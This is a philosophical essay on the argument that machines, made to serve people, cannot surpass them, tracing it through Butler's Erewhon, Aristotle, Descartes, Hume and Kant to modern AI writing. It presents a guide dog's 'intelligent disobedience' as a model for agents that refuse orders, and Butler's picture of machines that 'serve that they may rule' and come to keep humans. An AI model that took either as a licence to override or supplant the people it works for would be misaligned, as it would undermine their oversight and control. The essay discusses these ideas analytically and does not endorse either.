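# The argument that machines exist to serve people and so cannot surpass them

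## What the argument says and what "inferior" can mean

The subordination argument is that machines exist to serve human wants and "must therefore both now and ever be man's inferiors". The wording comes from *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel by the English writer Samuel Butler about a country whose people have given up most of their machinery. In chapter 24 (*The Machines* in the Standard Ebooks edition), an Erewhonian author who fears machines presents the argument as the reply he expects from his opponents, then attacks it. Parts of the argument are much older, as Aristotle compared slaves with tools in the fourth century BC. It is also still in use, since people who call artificial intelligence (AI) "just a tool" often mean that it will stay beneath us.

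Butler's Erewhonian gives the reply in one long sentence. Taken apart, it runs roughly like this:

1. However well machines come to hear and speak, they will do it for our advantage and not for their own.
2. A machine that stops giving the service people expect of it dies out.
3. Machines stand to people as the lower animals do, and a steam engine is only a more economical horse.
4. Machines owe their existence and their progress to their power of serving human wants.
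5. Therefore machines are inferior to people and always will be.

The opening line concedes that machines may hear and speak as well as you like, so "inferior" in the conclusion can hardly mean worse at hearing or speaking. Yet the same sentence in Butler also denies that machines are likely to develop into "a higher kind of life than man's", which sounds like a claim about what they will become as well as about whom they will work for. The conclusion also covers the whole future, although the claim that machines owe their progress to human wants is about the past.

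A close relative of the argument appears in recent writing on AI. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and that when a system fails in its purpose its manufacturers and operators modify it, which in his view underlines its "tool-like nature". This is Butler's first two premises with repair in place of extinction. Rehak's conclusion is a different one, though. He infers that AI systems have no agency, by which he means intentions and conscious decisions of their own and responsibility for them, and that talk of independent machines diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them. Someone could accept all of that and still expect the systems to outperform people at most things. (Rehak does have doubts about what AI can do, but they rest on separate grounds, mainly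 the way language models produce text.)

### Four senses of "inferior"

At least four different claims can hide in the word.

- Subordinate in purpose: people make, keep or improve the thing for the sake of their own ends.
- Subordinate in control: the thing in fact does what its users or owners direct, and they can stop it or change it.
- Inferior in worth: it counts for less, morally or in rank, whatever it can do.
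- Inferior in ability: it performs less well than people at a stated task or range of tasks.

These senses of "inferior" call for different kinds of evidence. You find out a machine's purpose by asking why people made it and why they keep it. You can check control by giving the machine an order or trying to switch it off, and the answer may change from one year to the next. Tests can measure ability, but the results are meaningful only for a specified task. Worth is an ethical question that tests can't settle.

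Butler's premises mostly concern the first two senses. The claims that machines work for our advantage and owe us their existence are about purpose. The claim that useless machines die out is about control, or at least one form of it, the power to get rid of things. The comparison with animals introduces rank with the word "lower", but doesn't specify in what respect machines are lower. Only the concession is about ability, and it counts against the conclusion that machines cannot surpass people.

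What something was made for does not determine its worth either. Some parents have conceived a child partly so that its cord blood could treat a sick sibling, and few people would say that the child counts for less for that reason. If a machine does count for less than a person, as nearly everyone believes of the machines built so far, the reason must be something other than its purpose, for instance that it feels nothing.

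### A crane, a calculator and a guide dog

The inference from purpose to ability fails in ordinary cases. Builders at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in England, use a crane nicknamed Big Carl that can carry 5,000 tonnes in a single lift, according to the company's figure in World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C receives world's biggest crane*. The human deadlift record, reported in Fitness Volt's *Raul Flores Makes History With a 511-kg (1,126.6-lb) Deadlift World Record* (2026), is a little over half a tonne. The two tasks differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a gap of nearly ten thousand times. The crane exists only for its owners' ends, it moves when an operator moves it, and nobody thinks it has moral claims. It is therefore inferior to us in three of the four senses, but it far surpasses us in the fourth, ability.

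A pocket calculator is a stronger example than a machine that lifts. One could object that people never ranked themselves by how much they could lift, but skill with figures did once count as a mark of intellect. Butler's 1872 chapter contrasts "man's vaunted power of calculation" with engines that already do sums "more quickly and correctly than we can". A calculator does nothing until someone presses its keys, yet it does arithmetic better than nearly everyone who owns one.

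The guide dog is the most instructive of the three, because it also shows that a servant can serve its owner's purpose without being under the owner's control. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017), in *She's a dog at the end of the day*, interviewed 63 British guide dog owners by telephone about their dogs' behaviour. The owners most praised safe behaviour in traffic, including refusals to obey. One had twice told the dog to go forward on a main road, but it would not move because a car was indicating. Trainers want this behaviour. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, a history of guide dog training in 1930s America, records that The Seeing Eye, an organisation that trained such dogs, called it "intelligent disobedience", at a time when trainers expected complete subservience from protection dogs. The dog on the main road served its owner best by disobeying, and it could do so because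 it saw the car and the owner did not. A sighted passer-by would have seen the car too, but the subordination argument compares a servant with the one it serves, and here the dog is better than its owner at the task that matters.

Owners do not hand over all control. For *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, Blokland, van Loef and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten instructors in the Netherlands who teach people with visual impairments to find their way. The instructors explained that a person using a white cane detects obstacles, whereas a dog avoids them and the person has to give up some control to it. But the owner must first memorise the route to be able to tell the dog what to look for and when. Some of the owners in the British interviews disliked dogs that chose the way themselves. So the person usually decides where to go, and the dog can refuse a particular step. An owner's organisation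 can still withdraw a dog from work for being too easily distracted or too fearful, which is a gentler form of Butler's second premise.

### The missing premise

To get from "machines exist to serve us" to "machines cannot surpass us", one has to add something like this:

*Nothing made to serve can exceed the one it serves.*

With that premise added, and assuming that future machines will also exist to serve, the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Without it, the conclusion about ability does not follow. But the added premise is false if "exceed" means "do better at some task", because a crane can lift more than the people it serves. A defender has to narrow the premise, perhaps to the claim that nothing made to serve can exceed its master across the whole range of tasks, or in some special capacity such as judgement or the choice of goals. Cranes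 and calculators do not refute these versions, since each does only one sort of thing.

But a narrower premise needs its own support, and the fact that machines serve people does not provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artifact as an object that someone intentionally makes, by modifying some material, to accomplish a purpose. None of those conditions limits how well the object performs. If anything, service is a reason to expect machines to surpass people, because people often build a machine for a job they do badly or slowly themselves. They use the crane Big Carl, for example, because they cannot lift 5,000 tonnes on their own.

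The defender could also fall back on one of the weaker senses of "inferior". If it only means subordinate in purpose, the conclusion holds for now but only repeats the premises. If it means subordinate in control, people's power to discard machines is evidence for the conclusion, for as long as they keep that power and can bear the consequences of using it. The Erewhonian challenges this point by replying that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". If it means lower in worth, the argument would need a moral premise.

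Much of the argument's history is a search for a premise that would connect serving people with being unable to surpass them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle doubted that made things exist in the same full sense as natural things. That might give a machine a lower rank, but it would not make it worse at anything. Later premises are more direct. One is that a program can contain no more than its programmers put into it, and another is that a thing whose purposes come from someone else is limited by those purposes.

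### Tools, language models and AI agents

Modern versions of the argument depend on whether an AI system is a tool. In what follows, a tool is something that people use for their own ends and that does nothing towards those ends until someone uses it, such as a hammer or a white cane.

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. In Rehak's description, the model takes what the user has typed (the prompt), calculates a very likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. ChatGPT is a product built around these models.

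A model gets its abilities from training, not from rules that programmers write for choosing the next word. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write, describes a network of simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the rest. They can base the reward on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is right.

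An AI agent is an AI system that pursues an assigned goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions itself. Developers typically make one by connecting a model to a memory, a web browser and the controls of a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans, acts and plans again. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word "tools" for the software through which an agent acts, so an agent can be a person's tool and also have tools of its own. The paper defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI", so an agent can serve another agent that in turn serves a person.

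How far do such systems resemble tools? A typical tool has a maker who built it for a purpose and understands how it works. It does one kind of job and lies idle until someone uses it.

AI systems clearly have the first feature, but it is less clear whose purpose counts. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that developers, data generators, procurers, deployers, users and overseers, often in several organisations, may all be involved in one system. Butler's phrase "our advantage" could refer to any of them, and their interests differ. Perhaps nobody intended some of a model's abilities, since new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. The standard definition of an artifact excludes by-products such as the shavings from woodcarving. A language model is certainly an artifact, but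 a few of its abilities somewhat resemble by-products.

A chatbot does nothing until someone types a prompt. An agent also needs an initial request, but it then works through many steps with little supervision, which makes it more like the dog than the cane. Rehak objects to calling such systems autonomous because their goals and rules come from outside and they are flexible only about the means. He may well be right about where the goals come from, but a hammer has no flexibility about means, and the owner of a guide dog relies on that flexibility.

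The sources disagree outright about whether current AI systems are narrow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. Rehak counts every existing system as specific to one domain and denies that any is "general purpose" in a meaningful way, including language models, because all they do is continue text. The dispute seems to be largely about whether to count operations or tasks. A language model's single operation, choosing the next word, can produce a translation, a summary or a working computer program. Comparing abilities requires counting tasks, and by that count language models are not narrow. This matters for the missing premise, whose restricted versions escaped refutation only because cranes and calculators each do one sort of thing.

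The last issue is how well people understand the machine. Engineers can work out from a crane's design how much it will lift. The inner workings of AI models "remain poorly understood", according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the patterns a model uses arise during training and aren't written by hand. A model can still be a servant even if people don't understand it, just as people worked with horses and dogs for thousands of years without knowing how their brains functioned. But developers cannot tell from a model's design what it can do or whether it will follow instructions, so they have to test it. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky the system will be once people are using it.

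## Tools, slaves and made things from Aristotle to Kant

Two ideas much older than Butler fail to supply the missing premise, that nothing made to serve can exceed the one it serves, though both appear to. The first, that a servant ranks below its master by nature, sounds like Aristotle, but he reasons in nearly the opposite direction from anyone who would cite him for the premise. The second is that an effect cannot be greater than its cause, so a machine cannot be greater than the person who made it. René Descartes stated the general principle in 1641.

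### Shuttles that weave by themselves

In *The Politics*, Aristotle argues that a household needs property, which he defines as a stock of instruments for living. These instruments can be lifeless or alive. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. In the same way, Aristotle says, a slave is a living instrument of the household and takes precedence over its other instruments.

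Aristotle then imagines that every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the moving statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus or the tripods that the god Hephaestus built to enter the gods' assembly by themselves. The shuttle would weave and the plectrum would pluck the lyre with no hand to guide them. Master craftsmen would then need no assistants, and masters would need no slaves.

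Aristotle imagines instruments with the skills of weavers and musicians, and he still treats them as instruments because they carry out someone else's will. They are subordinate in purpose and control, but he states no limit on their ability and gives no hint that they would have to play worse than a person. The word "anticipating" also implies more than obedience. Unlike a hammer, an instrument that anticipates has to act before anyone gives an order, so it must somehow get its owner's wishes right.

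Who gains from such an arrangement? In the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle puts the craftsman and his tool, the soul and its body, and the master and his slave side by side, and holds that in each case the user benefits. A slave is "a tool with a soul" and a tool is "a slave without a soul", in the translation by Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*. That is close to the first premise of the reply in *Erewhon*, that machines will work for our advantage and not their own. Yet in *The Politics* Aristotle insists that slavery benefits both parties when each is naturally suited to his position, and many commentators have accused him of contradicting himself. Lockwood thinks he can be defended. A "common" benefit requires two separate people with a shared goal, and Aristotle denies that master and slave have one. What they have is the "same" benefit, because he regards the slave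 as a part of the master, a living but detached part of his body. (Lockwood admits that the distinction looks much less secure once one steps away from the text.)

This idea that the servant is part of the master can be used to support the subordination argument. If it is true, whatever the servant does well the master also does well, so the servant can no more surpass the master than a hand can surpass its owner. People talk about tools this way when they say that a driver moved forty tonnes of earth in a morning, although the digger moved it.

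The reasoning can also run the other way. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, compares the slave to a pair of glasses, or to a stick that someone uses to probe a space they can't reach. He then points out that, on Aristotle's theory, the master is also a kind of "cognitive prosthesis" for the slave, because he supplies judgement that the slave lacks. Each extends the other, and the slave counts as the part only because the master uses the slave and not the other way round. Control therefore determines who gets the credit. But crediting the master with a dinner the slave cooked doesn't give the master the skill to cook it, and this way of assigning credit can't be applied if people become unsure who is directing whom.

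### Why Aristotle puts the slave lower

Aristotle needs a reason why anyone should be a slave, and he knows that some of his contemporaries think slavery is merely a matter of law and therefore unjust. He begins by claiming that throughout nature, wherever parts make up a whole, one part rules and another obeys. In his examples, the soul rules the body, the intellect rules the appetites, and men rule women. Humans also rule animals, and he thinks tame animals have a better nature than wild ones and are "better off when they are ruled by man" because that is how they survive.

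Aristotle then applies the pattern to people. In his view, those who differ from others as much as body differs from soul, and who can do nothing better than bodily work, are slaves by nature. Such a person shares in reason enough to apprehend it but doesn't possess it. Other animals cannot even apprehend reason and follow their instincts. He remarks only after this that people use slaves and tame animals in much the same way, since both serve the needs of life with their bodies.

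Aristotle starts from a supposed lack of reason, infers that the person who lacks it ought to be ruled, and treats that person's usefulness as something that goes along with being ruled. The subordination argument instead moves from usefulness to inferiority. Aristotle had a good reason not to argue that way. Greek armies enslaved their prisoners, since by custom whatever the victors took in war belonged to them. If serving showed that someone was inferior, a man of the highest rank would turn out to be a natural slave as soon as an enemy captured and sold him. Aristotle rejects this and concludes that some slaves are not slaves by nature and some free people are not free by nature. He thinks nature aims to give slaves strong bodies and free people upright ones but often fails, so one cannot tell them apart by looking.

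Even Aristotle, who believed in natural slavery, would not have accepted service as proof that a person is inferior. One would have to examine the servant's ability to reason separately, and the same applies to a machine.

Aristotle's remarks about animals don't support the argument either. "Better off" refers to what is good for the animal, not what it can do. He calls the ox the poor man's slave, and the poor man keeps an ox because it can pull a plough through soil that he could not. Heath also stresses that the comparison between slaves and tame animals is limited. Aristotle finds them similar only in how people use them, and he does so immediately after distinguishing slaves, who respond to reason, from animals, which do not.

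Aristotle's short passage on knowledge is even harder to reconcile with the idea that service implies a lack of ability. He says there is a science of being a slave, and that a man in Syracuse made money by teaching slaves their ordinary duties. Such training could extend to things like cookery. There is also a science of being a master, but it is "not anything great or wonderful", since the master "need only know how to order" what the slave must know how to carry out. Masters who can afford it leave even the ordering to a steward and spend their time on philosophy or politics. Heath adds that the steward was himself a slave. One slave therefore ran the household and planned the work that other slaves did.

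In the household Aristotle describes, the servants are better than the master at nearly every task the house requires. Aristotle still places the master above them because he ranks people by the kind of life they can lead, and he thinks skill at necessary work counts for little toward that. He calls all such knowledge servile, so being good at the work is, if anything, a sign of the lower position.

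### What the natural slave is meant to lack

The remaining version of the missing premise is narrower and concerns a special capacity such as judgement. Aristotle does think that natural slaves lack such a capacity. Heath tries to identify it by elimination, asking at each step what Aristotle could have believed given facts he plainly knew.

Aristotle thought that non-Greeks in general were natural slaves. He cannot have thought them unable to reason, since he credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics, regarded the Babylonians as good astronomers, and knew that the Persian king Xerxes had moved an army into Greece. The defect he saw in them must then have been in practical reason, which concerns how to live and act. Yet he does not seem to have thought that they had no idea of right and wrong, because he mentions the Triballians, a people of the northern Balkans who thought it fine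 to sacrifice one's father. They had the idea of a fine action and acted on it, although they were horribly wrong about which actions were fine.

That leaves deliberation, which means working back from a goal to the action that will achieve it. But a craftsman making a new kind of pot does that too, so Heath narrows the deficit again, to what he calls global deliberation. Suppose someone wants to help a hungry person and there is food within reach. The obvious plan is to hand it over, but the food belongs to somebody else and stealing it would be shameful, so the helper has to persuade the owner or find other food. On this reading, a natural slave can plan the steps towards one good end but can't keep the plan consistent with everything else that matters in a good life. Heath concludes, "In every other respect a natural slave may be extremely intelligent". He compares the condition to his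 own weakness at puzzles that involve picking out a rotated drawing of an object. He understands the right answer when someone shows it to him, but he can't find it himself.

Heath regards Aristotle's theory of natural slavery as false and observes that, as a northern European, he would himself count as a natural slave under it.

The Oxford white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas 2024) describes the gap rather differently. It takes the natural slave to be incapable of recognising what is valuable for its own sake, or of giving the right reasons for choosing one means over another. Heath's Triballians are evidence against the first half of that description, since they did value something for its own sake. The disagreement would matter in applying the idea to machines. On the Oxford reading, a machine would resemble the natural slave if it had no view about what is worth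 doing. On Heath's reading, a machine might have such views, and even state them well, but would lose track of them when a real situation involved several considerations at once. An examiner could test for this second failing by giving the machine suitable problems.

Neither reading supports the narrower premise, though. Aristotle claims that certain people should serve because they lack judgement. It does not follow that whatever serves lacks judgement, especially if it serves for a different reason, such as because a company built it to do so.

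The people to whom Aristotle attributed this defect did not have it. Heath suspects that the belief survived because the supposed defect was so narrow. It left technical and theoretical reasoning untouched, so no pyramid or astronomical table counted against it, and ordinary confirmation bias could sustain the belief. Someone who says that a machine "only" calculates, or "only" carries out tasks, and lacks true judgement should be able to say what the machine would have to do to show otherwise. Heath also cites a 1985 psychological study in which the researcher randomly assigned people higher and lower roles. The roles biased how participants perceived one another's traits, even though they knew the assignment was random. If that is a general tendency, then the fact that something takes orders from us is a reason to be wary of our impression that it is less able.

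### Aristotle's mistake as a warning about AI

Ober and Tasioulas want to keep much of Aristotle's framework. They hold that AI systems should be "intelligent tools", which people use after deciding which ends are worth pursuing and which means are acceptable. But they also treat his theory of slavery as a warning, and they explain his error as wishful thinking. Aristotle believed that a good life needs leisure, that leisure needs somebody else's labour, and that working under another person's direction stunts the worker's character. A just city would therefore require workers who lose nothing by serving. He had every reason to doubt that such people existed, so, in the white paper's words, he "willed them into being".

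Heath agrees that Aristotle's theory of natural slavery met a need. As he reconstructs it, no one could have lived well by Aristotle's standards unless natural slaves existed, and Aristotle thought that nature does nothing in vain. The same pressure could arise again, because a firm that sells or relies on AI systems would find it convenient if those systems couldn't mind how they were used and couldn't know better than their users. That convenience wouldn't make the belief that they are like this false, but it would be a reason to ask for evidence.

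Ober and Tasioulas conclude in their white paper that people should not try to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intellectual abilities across the board. If people did create AGIs, "we could not morally use them as tools", even if we kept the power to do so. Ober and Tasioulas explicitly separate control from worth, so in their view an AGI's complete obedience would not show that we were entitled to give it orders.

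Ober and Tasioulas, writing in 2024 with GPT-4 among their examples, call present AI systems tools because of how those systems differ from people. Large language models do not share our biology or live in a human community. A system can pursue a goal that someone gives it, but it does not ask whether it should pursue that goal. They think it would be foolhardy to pronounce in advance on how far AI can develop. Since they conclude that present systems are tools by comparing abilities, calling a system a tool cannot also prove that its abilities will stay limited.

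Their moral claim about AGI is more open to question. They argue that human morality is rooted in human nature, and that an AGI would probably have no recognisable human nature, which raises "deep and unfathomable questions" about what would be good for it. This is hard to reconcile with their flat statement that using an AGI as a tool would repeat Aristotle's error. The people whose enslavement Aristotle defended had ordinary human interests, which slavery damaged. A machine might reason as well as a person and still have no interests. It would be safer to warn against overconfidence, because Aristotle was sure that he knew what his slaves lacked, and he was wrong about beings far more like himself than any machine is.

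### Whether an effect can exceed its cause

The other candidate for the missing premise is a principle about causes rather than masters. Descartes says in *Meditation III* that there must be "as much reality in the efficient and total cause as in its effect", where the efficient cause is whatever brings the effect about. He thinks this is obvious, since anything in the effect that the cause lacked would have come from nothing. He concludes that something more perfect can never be the effect of something less perfect.

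He gives two examples. A stone can begin to exist only if its cause contains, "formally or eminently", everything that goes into the stone. To contain a property formally is to have it, and to contain it eminently is to have it in some higher form. Likewise, only a cause at least as perfect in kind as heat can produce heat in something that was cold.

Descartes uses the principle in a proof of God's existence. He holds that the cause of an idea must be at least as real as the thing the idea represents. By this standard, he could have produced most of his ideas himself. He could have put together the idea of an angel from other ideas, and he sees nothing in his ideas of physical objects that he could not have produced. But he also has an idea of an infinite being, and he is finite. He concludes that he cannot have produced that idea himself and that an infinite being must have given it to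 him.

Machines play no part in this proof, but its principle could be used to argue that a machine, as an effect, cannot be more perfect than the maker who caused it. That argument would not limit a machine's skill, because "reality", as Descartes uses the word, does not measure skill. His scale has three levels, from lowest to highest: qualities and states, such as a shape or a feeling; substances, which can exist by themselves; and the infinite substance. He says outright that he and a stone are both substances, despite how different they are. An engineer and a crane would therefore be on the same level, even if the crane could lift 5,000 tonnes.

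A defender could reply that intelligence is surely a perfection, and that Descartes speaks of perfection as well as reality. Even so, his principle is about the *total* cause, and a maker is never the total cause of what they make. When a dropped match sets a forest on fire, the fire gives off far more heat than the match did because the wood and the air were causes too. A crane gets its strength from steel and its energy from fuel or the electricity supply, not from the engineer's muscles. In both cases the effect exceeds one of its causes but not all of them together. The equivalent question for a program is whether anything besides its programmers goes into it, and with programs that learn from data, it seems that something does.

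One could also defend the principle by saying that the engineer contains the crane's lifting power "eminently", in the higher form of knowing how to build cranes, but then the principle no longer rules anything out. Whatever people manage to build, one can say afterwards that they contained it eminently. Descartes himself uses the word with some freedom. He believes that as a thinking thing he has no shape and takes up no space, yet he suggests that shape and extension may be in him eminently, so that his ideas of them need no outside source.

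### Descartes's two tests for machines

Descartes used a different argument when he wrote about what machines can do. In the fifth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagines a machine that looks and moves like a human being, and offers two tests for telling it apart from a real one.

Descartes's first test is language. He allows that a machine might utter words, and even words that fit what someone is doing to it, such as crying out in pain when touched in a certain place. But he argues that it could not arrange words in different ways to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest people can.

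Descartes's second test concerns the range of things a machine can do. It might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and not by understanding. For Descartes, reason is a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation, while a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He thinks it impossible for all practical purposes that a machine could contain enough arrangements to act in every circumstance of life as reason enables us to act.

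Descartes already accepted in 1637 that machines can surpass people at some tasks. He pointed out that a clock, made only of wheels and springs, measures time more accurately than people can with all their wisdom. He argued instead that no machine could match people across the whole range of tasks. He based this claim on how machines work and never appealed to the fact that they serve us.

Descartes regarded an animal's body as a machine built by God and far better ordered than anything people could invent, yet he still denied that animals have reason. If even an infinitely capable maker produces machines without reason, the limit lies in being a machine, not in who made it. It would therefore be odd to cite him for the view that machines cannot exceed their makers because their makers are only human.

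Descartes's language test has held up less well than his other test. Language models routinely answer questions no one anticipated in sentences no one wrote beforehand, so anyone who takes the test as he described it, as a test of replies, has to admit that machines now do at least most of what he thought they never could. Ober and Tasioulas resist crediting the models with beliefs or understanding. They quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that our ordinary grounds for talking about beliefs are missing when we talk to such a system. That may be right, but it creates a problem for a follower of Descartes. He chose conversation because he thought it was outward evidence of thought that no machine could produce. If a machine can converse without thinking, his followers need some other evidence of thought.

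Descartes's argument about range depends on the assumption that every action needs its own prepared arrangement of parts. AI systems that learn from examples do not work that way. We would have to measure their range to know whether it is as wide as a person's. In 2024, Ober and Tasioulas still pointed to spectacular errors by AI systems that no normal human being would make, which is roughly the pattern Descartes predicted.

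Aristotle also argued that an instrument is at its best when it has only one use. Nature, he writes, does not behave like the smith who makes the Delphian knife for many uses. This argument does draw a conclusion about ability from purpose, and it has some force, since a penknife with a saw blade is a poor saw. But he is comparing a general tool with a specialised one, which gives no reason to think that the general tool must be worse than a person.

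### The ship's carpenter

If the principle that an effect can't exceed its cause applied to makers and the things they make, a superb product would prove that its maker was superb. Hume attacked that inference in *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death. One of his speakers, Cleanthes, argues that the world resembles the things people design and so must come from a mind resembling ours. Another, Philo, replies that even a perfect world would not show that its maker deserved the credit.

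Philo's example is a ship. Anyone who looks at such a complicated, useful and beautiful machine will think highly of the carpenter's ingenuity. Then they meet him and find "a stupid mechanic" who copied an art that people had improved over many ages, through "multiplied trials, mistakes, corrections, deliberations, and controversies". Philo suggests that worlds might have a similar history, with many botched attempts before this one. He adds that many people usually join in building a house or a ship, so each needs only a share of the talents that the finished work seems to require.

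Philo's purpose is theological, and he doesn't claim to know how the world began, but his point about shipbuilding doesn't depend on the theology. A person can make something whose design they could not have thought of, if they are able to copy and the design they copy has been improving.

A defender of Descartes can fairly reply that the carpenter was never the total cause of the ship, which includes all the shipwrights who came before him, and that the ship does not exceed all of them together. This saves the principle as Descartes worded it. But it does not help the subordination argument, because the people whom machines are supposed never to surpass are individuals, and the defender has conceded that a product may contain far more ingenuity than any individual had.

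It's also doubtful whether past shipwrights account for everything. Suppose a builder makes the hull a little narrower, for no particular reason, and the ship sails faster, so others copy the change. Another builder makes a change that sinks the ship, and nobody copies it. After enough repetitions the hulls are excellent, and possibly no one who worked on them could have explained why. Some of what made the design good came from the sea, because how ships performed there determined which changes were copied. Hume does not go as far as this, and his list includes deliberation as well as trial. But trial and error can produce a result that no one involved fully understands.

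Hume's carpenter shows that a good design need not come from an equally good designer. A ship may embody more skill than its carpenter has, but it has no skill at carpentry. To extend the example to a machine that thinks better than its makers, one would need a case in which the thing designed is itself an ability to solve problems.

### Kant's watch

Immanuel Kant asks what living things have that machines lack. In section 65 of his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), headed "Things regarded as natural purposes are organised beings", he compares an organism with a watch.

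Every part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, and each moves the next. But the cause of the parts and of their arrangement lies outside the watch, in someone who had an idea of the whole and built it accordingly. That is why one wheel does not make another, and a watch is even less able to make other watches by organising new material. A watch also does not replace missing parts or repair itself when it goes wrong.

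Kant's example of an organism is a tree, which produces other trees of its kind, grows by turning what it takes in into its own substance, and has leaves that depend on the trunk while also keeping it alive. He calls such a thing a natural purpose, meaning that it is both cause and effect of itself. In his view, a machine has only the power to move, whereas an organism also has the power to form itself and its offspring.

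The things Kant says a watch can't do are all things that an organism does to maintain or reproduce itself. They look like limits on the watch's ability, but they have no obvious connection with performance at anything else. A tree, for example, can do all of them but can't tell the time. Kant's criterion would also rank moss above every machine ever built, including those that outdo people at arithmetic. That ranking may be good for some purposes, but it doesn't measure ability.

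Kant's list of what a watch cannot do describes the watches of his time. An automated factory whose machines built more machines of the same kind and repaired any that broke would do most of the things on the list. Kant could still object that engineers had the idea of the whole and gave the factory its form. His objection would then be about where the form came from rather than what the factory can do. Some present-day writers build on this difference in origin when they argue that only organisms have purposes of their own.

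Kant was also careful about how much he claimed to know. In section 75 of the *Critique* he distinguishes two statements. One is that certain natural things could arise only from a cause that acts on intentions. The other is that *our* minds can make sense of those things only by thinking of such a cause. Only the first statement is about the objects themselves. Kant's title for the section describes the idea of purpose in nature as a principle for our judgement.

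James Kreines, in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* (the German word means "natural purpose"), examines the awkwardness of the resulting position. Kant denies that a Newton could ever make even a blade of grass comprehensible in mechanical terms. Yet he insists almost immediately afterward on leaving open whether living things came from "mere mechanism". So for all Kant claims to know, mechanism may already have produced everything that he says a watch lacks. Kant gives a reason to think that we could not understand such a process, but this is far from proving that machines will never do what organisms do.

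Kant's account undermines the comparison between animals and machines on which the subordination argument relies. On Heath's reading, Aristotle thought that nature provides plants as food for animals, and animals as food, clothing and tools for people. Kant, in section 63, separates a thing's usefulness to something else from its own inner organisation, and he denies that usefulness alone entitles us to call a natural thing a purpose of nature. Cattle eat grass and people eat cattle, but this doesn't show that grass or cattle exist for the sake of those who eat them. A watch does exist for the sake of its owner. So if Kant is right, a horse and a steam engine may do the same work for a farmer and still differ in the respect that the argument needs them to share, because only the engine owes its form to the use that people have for it.

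## Samuel Butler's steam engines and domestic animals, 1863 to 1872

For Kant, a horse and an engine differ in where their forms come from. In 1859 Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* offered a new account of how living things got their forms. Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, noticed that much of this account would also fit engines. He had sailed from England in October 1859, soon after finishing at Cambridge, and got Darwin's book shortly after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed a letter from him signed "Cellarius".

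In that letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of nature alongside plants and animals. He argues that people are building their own successors as rulers of the earth. He predicts that machines will in time surpass people in power and self-control, and will keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. He recommends destroying every machine immediately.

The letter contains much of the answer to the subordination argument but does not state the argument, which Butler sets out nine years later in *Erewhon*. Between the two, he published an expanded version of the letter in London and a second article in The Press that contradicted the letter. He traces the novel's chapters on machines to these pieces in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901). The chapters are a treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to give up their machinery. The treatise's author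 gives several replies to the subordination argument, which do not all attack the same part of it.

### How serving improves the servant

In the 1863 letter, Butler regrets that he knows too little to trace how "subservience to the use of man" has done for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. The idea is that people copy the designs that work and abandon the rest, as with the hulls of ships. Butler's example is the watch, which he says developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.

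The American botanist Asa Gray had already used a similar comparison in 1860 to explain Darwin's theory, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines. Gray wrote that boat owners try new rigs and rudders and keep the best for each use, until one primitive boat has given rise to skiffs and sloops. Butler instead used animals to predict what machines would become.

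Butler accepts the subordination argument's premises that machines die out when they stop serving us and that they owe their progress to serving us, but he uses them against its conclusion. Serving us improves machines because we scrap the worse designs, and nothing in that process makes the improvement stop at the level of the people served. A manufacturer of calculating engines who keeps the designs that make the fewest mistakes has no reason to stop once they make as few as he does. This is probably Butler's best reply, and it is about the machines' ability.

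The fact that people select machines is relevant to who controls the process, but it does not limit how good the machines can get. *Babbage Meets Darwin* mentions a 1910 newsletter editorial that rejected comparisons between technology and evolution because technology requires conscious human choice. Butler had already acknowledged the human role in a footnote to his letter, where he says that human selection acts more promptly than nature but makes mistakes. Animal breeders also choose consciously, and biologists call the result artificial selection.

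If anything, conscious choice helps machines evolve. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, describes how Butler later turned against Darwin's version of evolution. Butler argued from his experience of breeding sheep that selection among chance variations would only lead to stagnation, and that something must give the variations "a definite aim". Biologists have mostly disagreed with him about animals. But engineers do vary their designs with an aim, so machines meet even Butler's later, stricter condition.

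In chapter 24 of the Standard Ebooks text of *Erewhon*, the Erewhonian adds competition between people to his argument. Animals improve by struggling with one another, but machines can't struggle, so people do it for them. Anyone who neglects to use and develop the best machinery falls behind his rivals and may even die. This weakens the owner's power to discard machines, since he can scrap an engine whenever he likes but will fall behind unless he replaces it with one at least as good. The Erewhonian concludes that machines "serve that they may rule", which implies a strategy, though the mechanism he describes requires only competition between owners.

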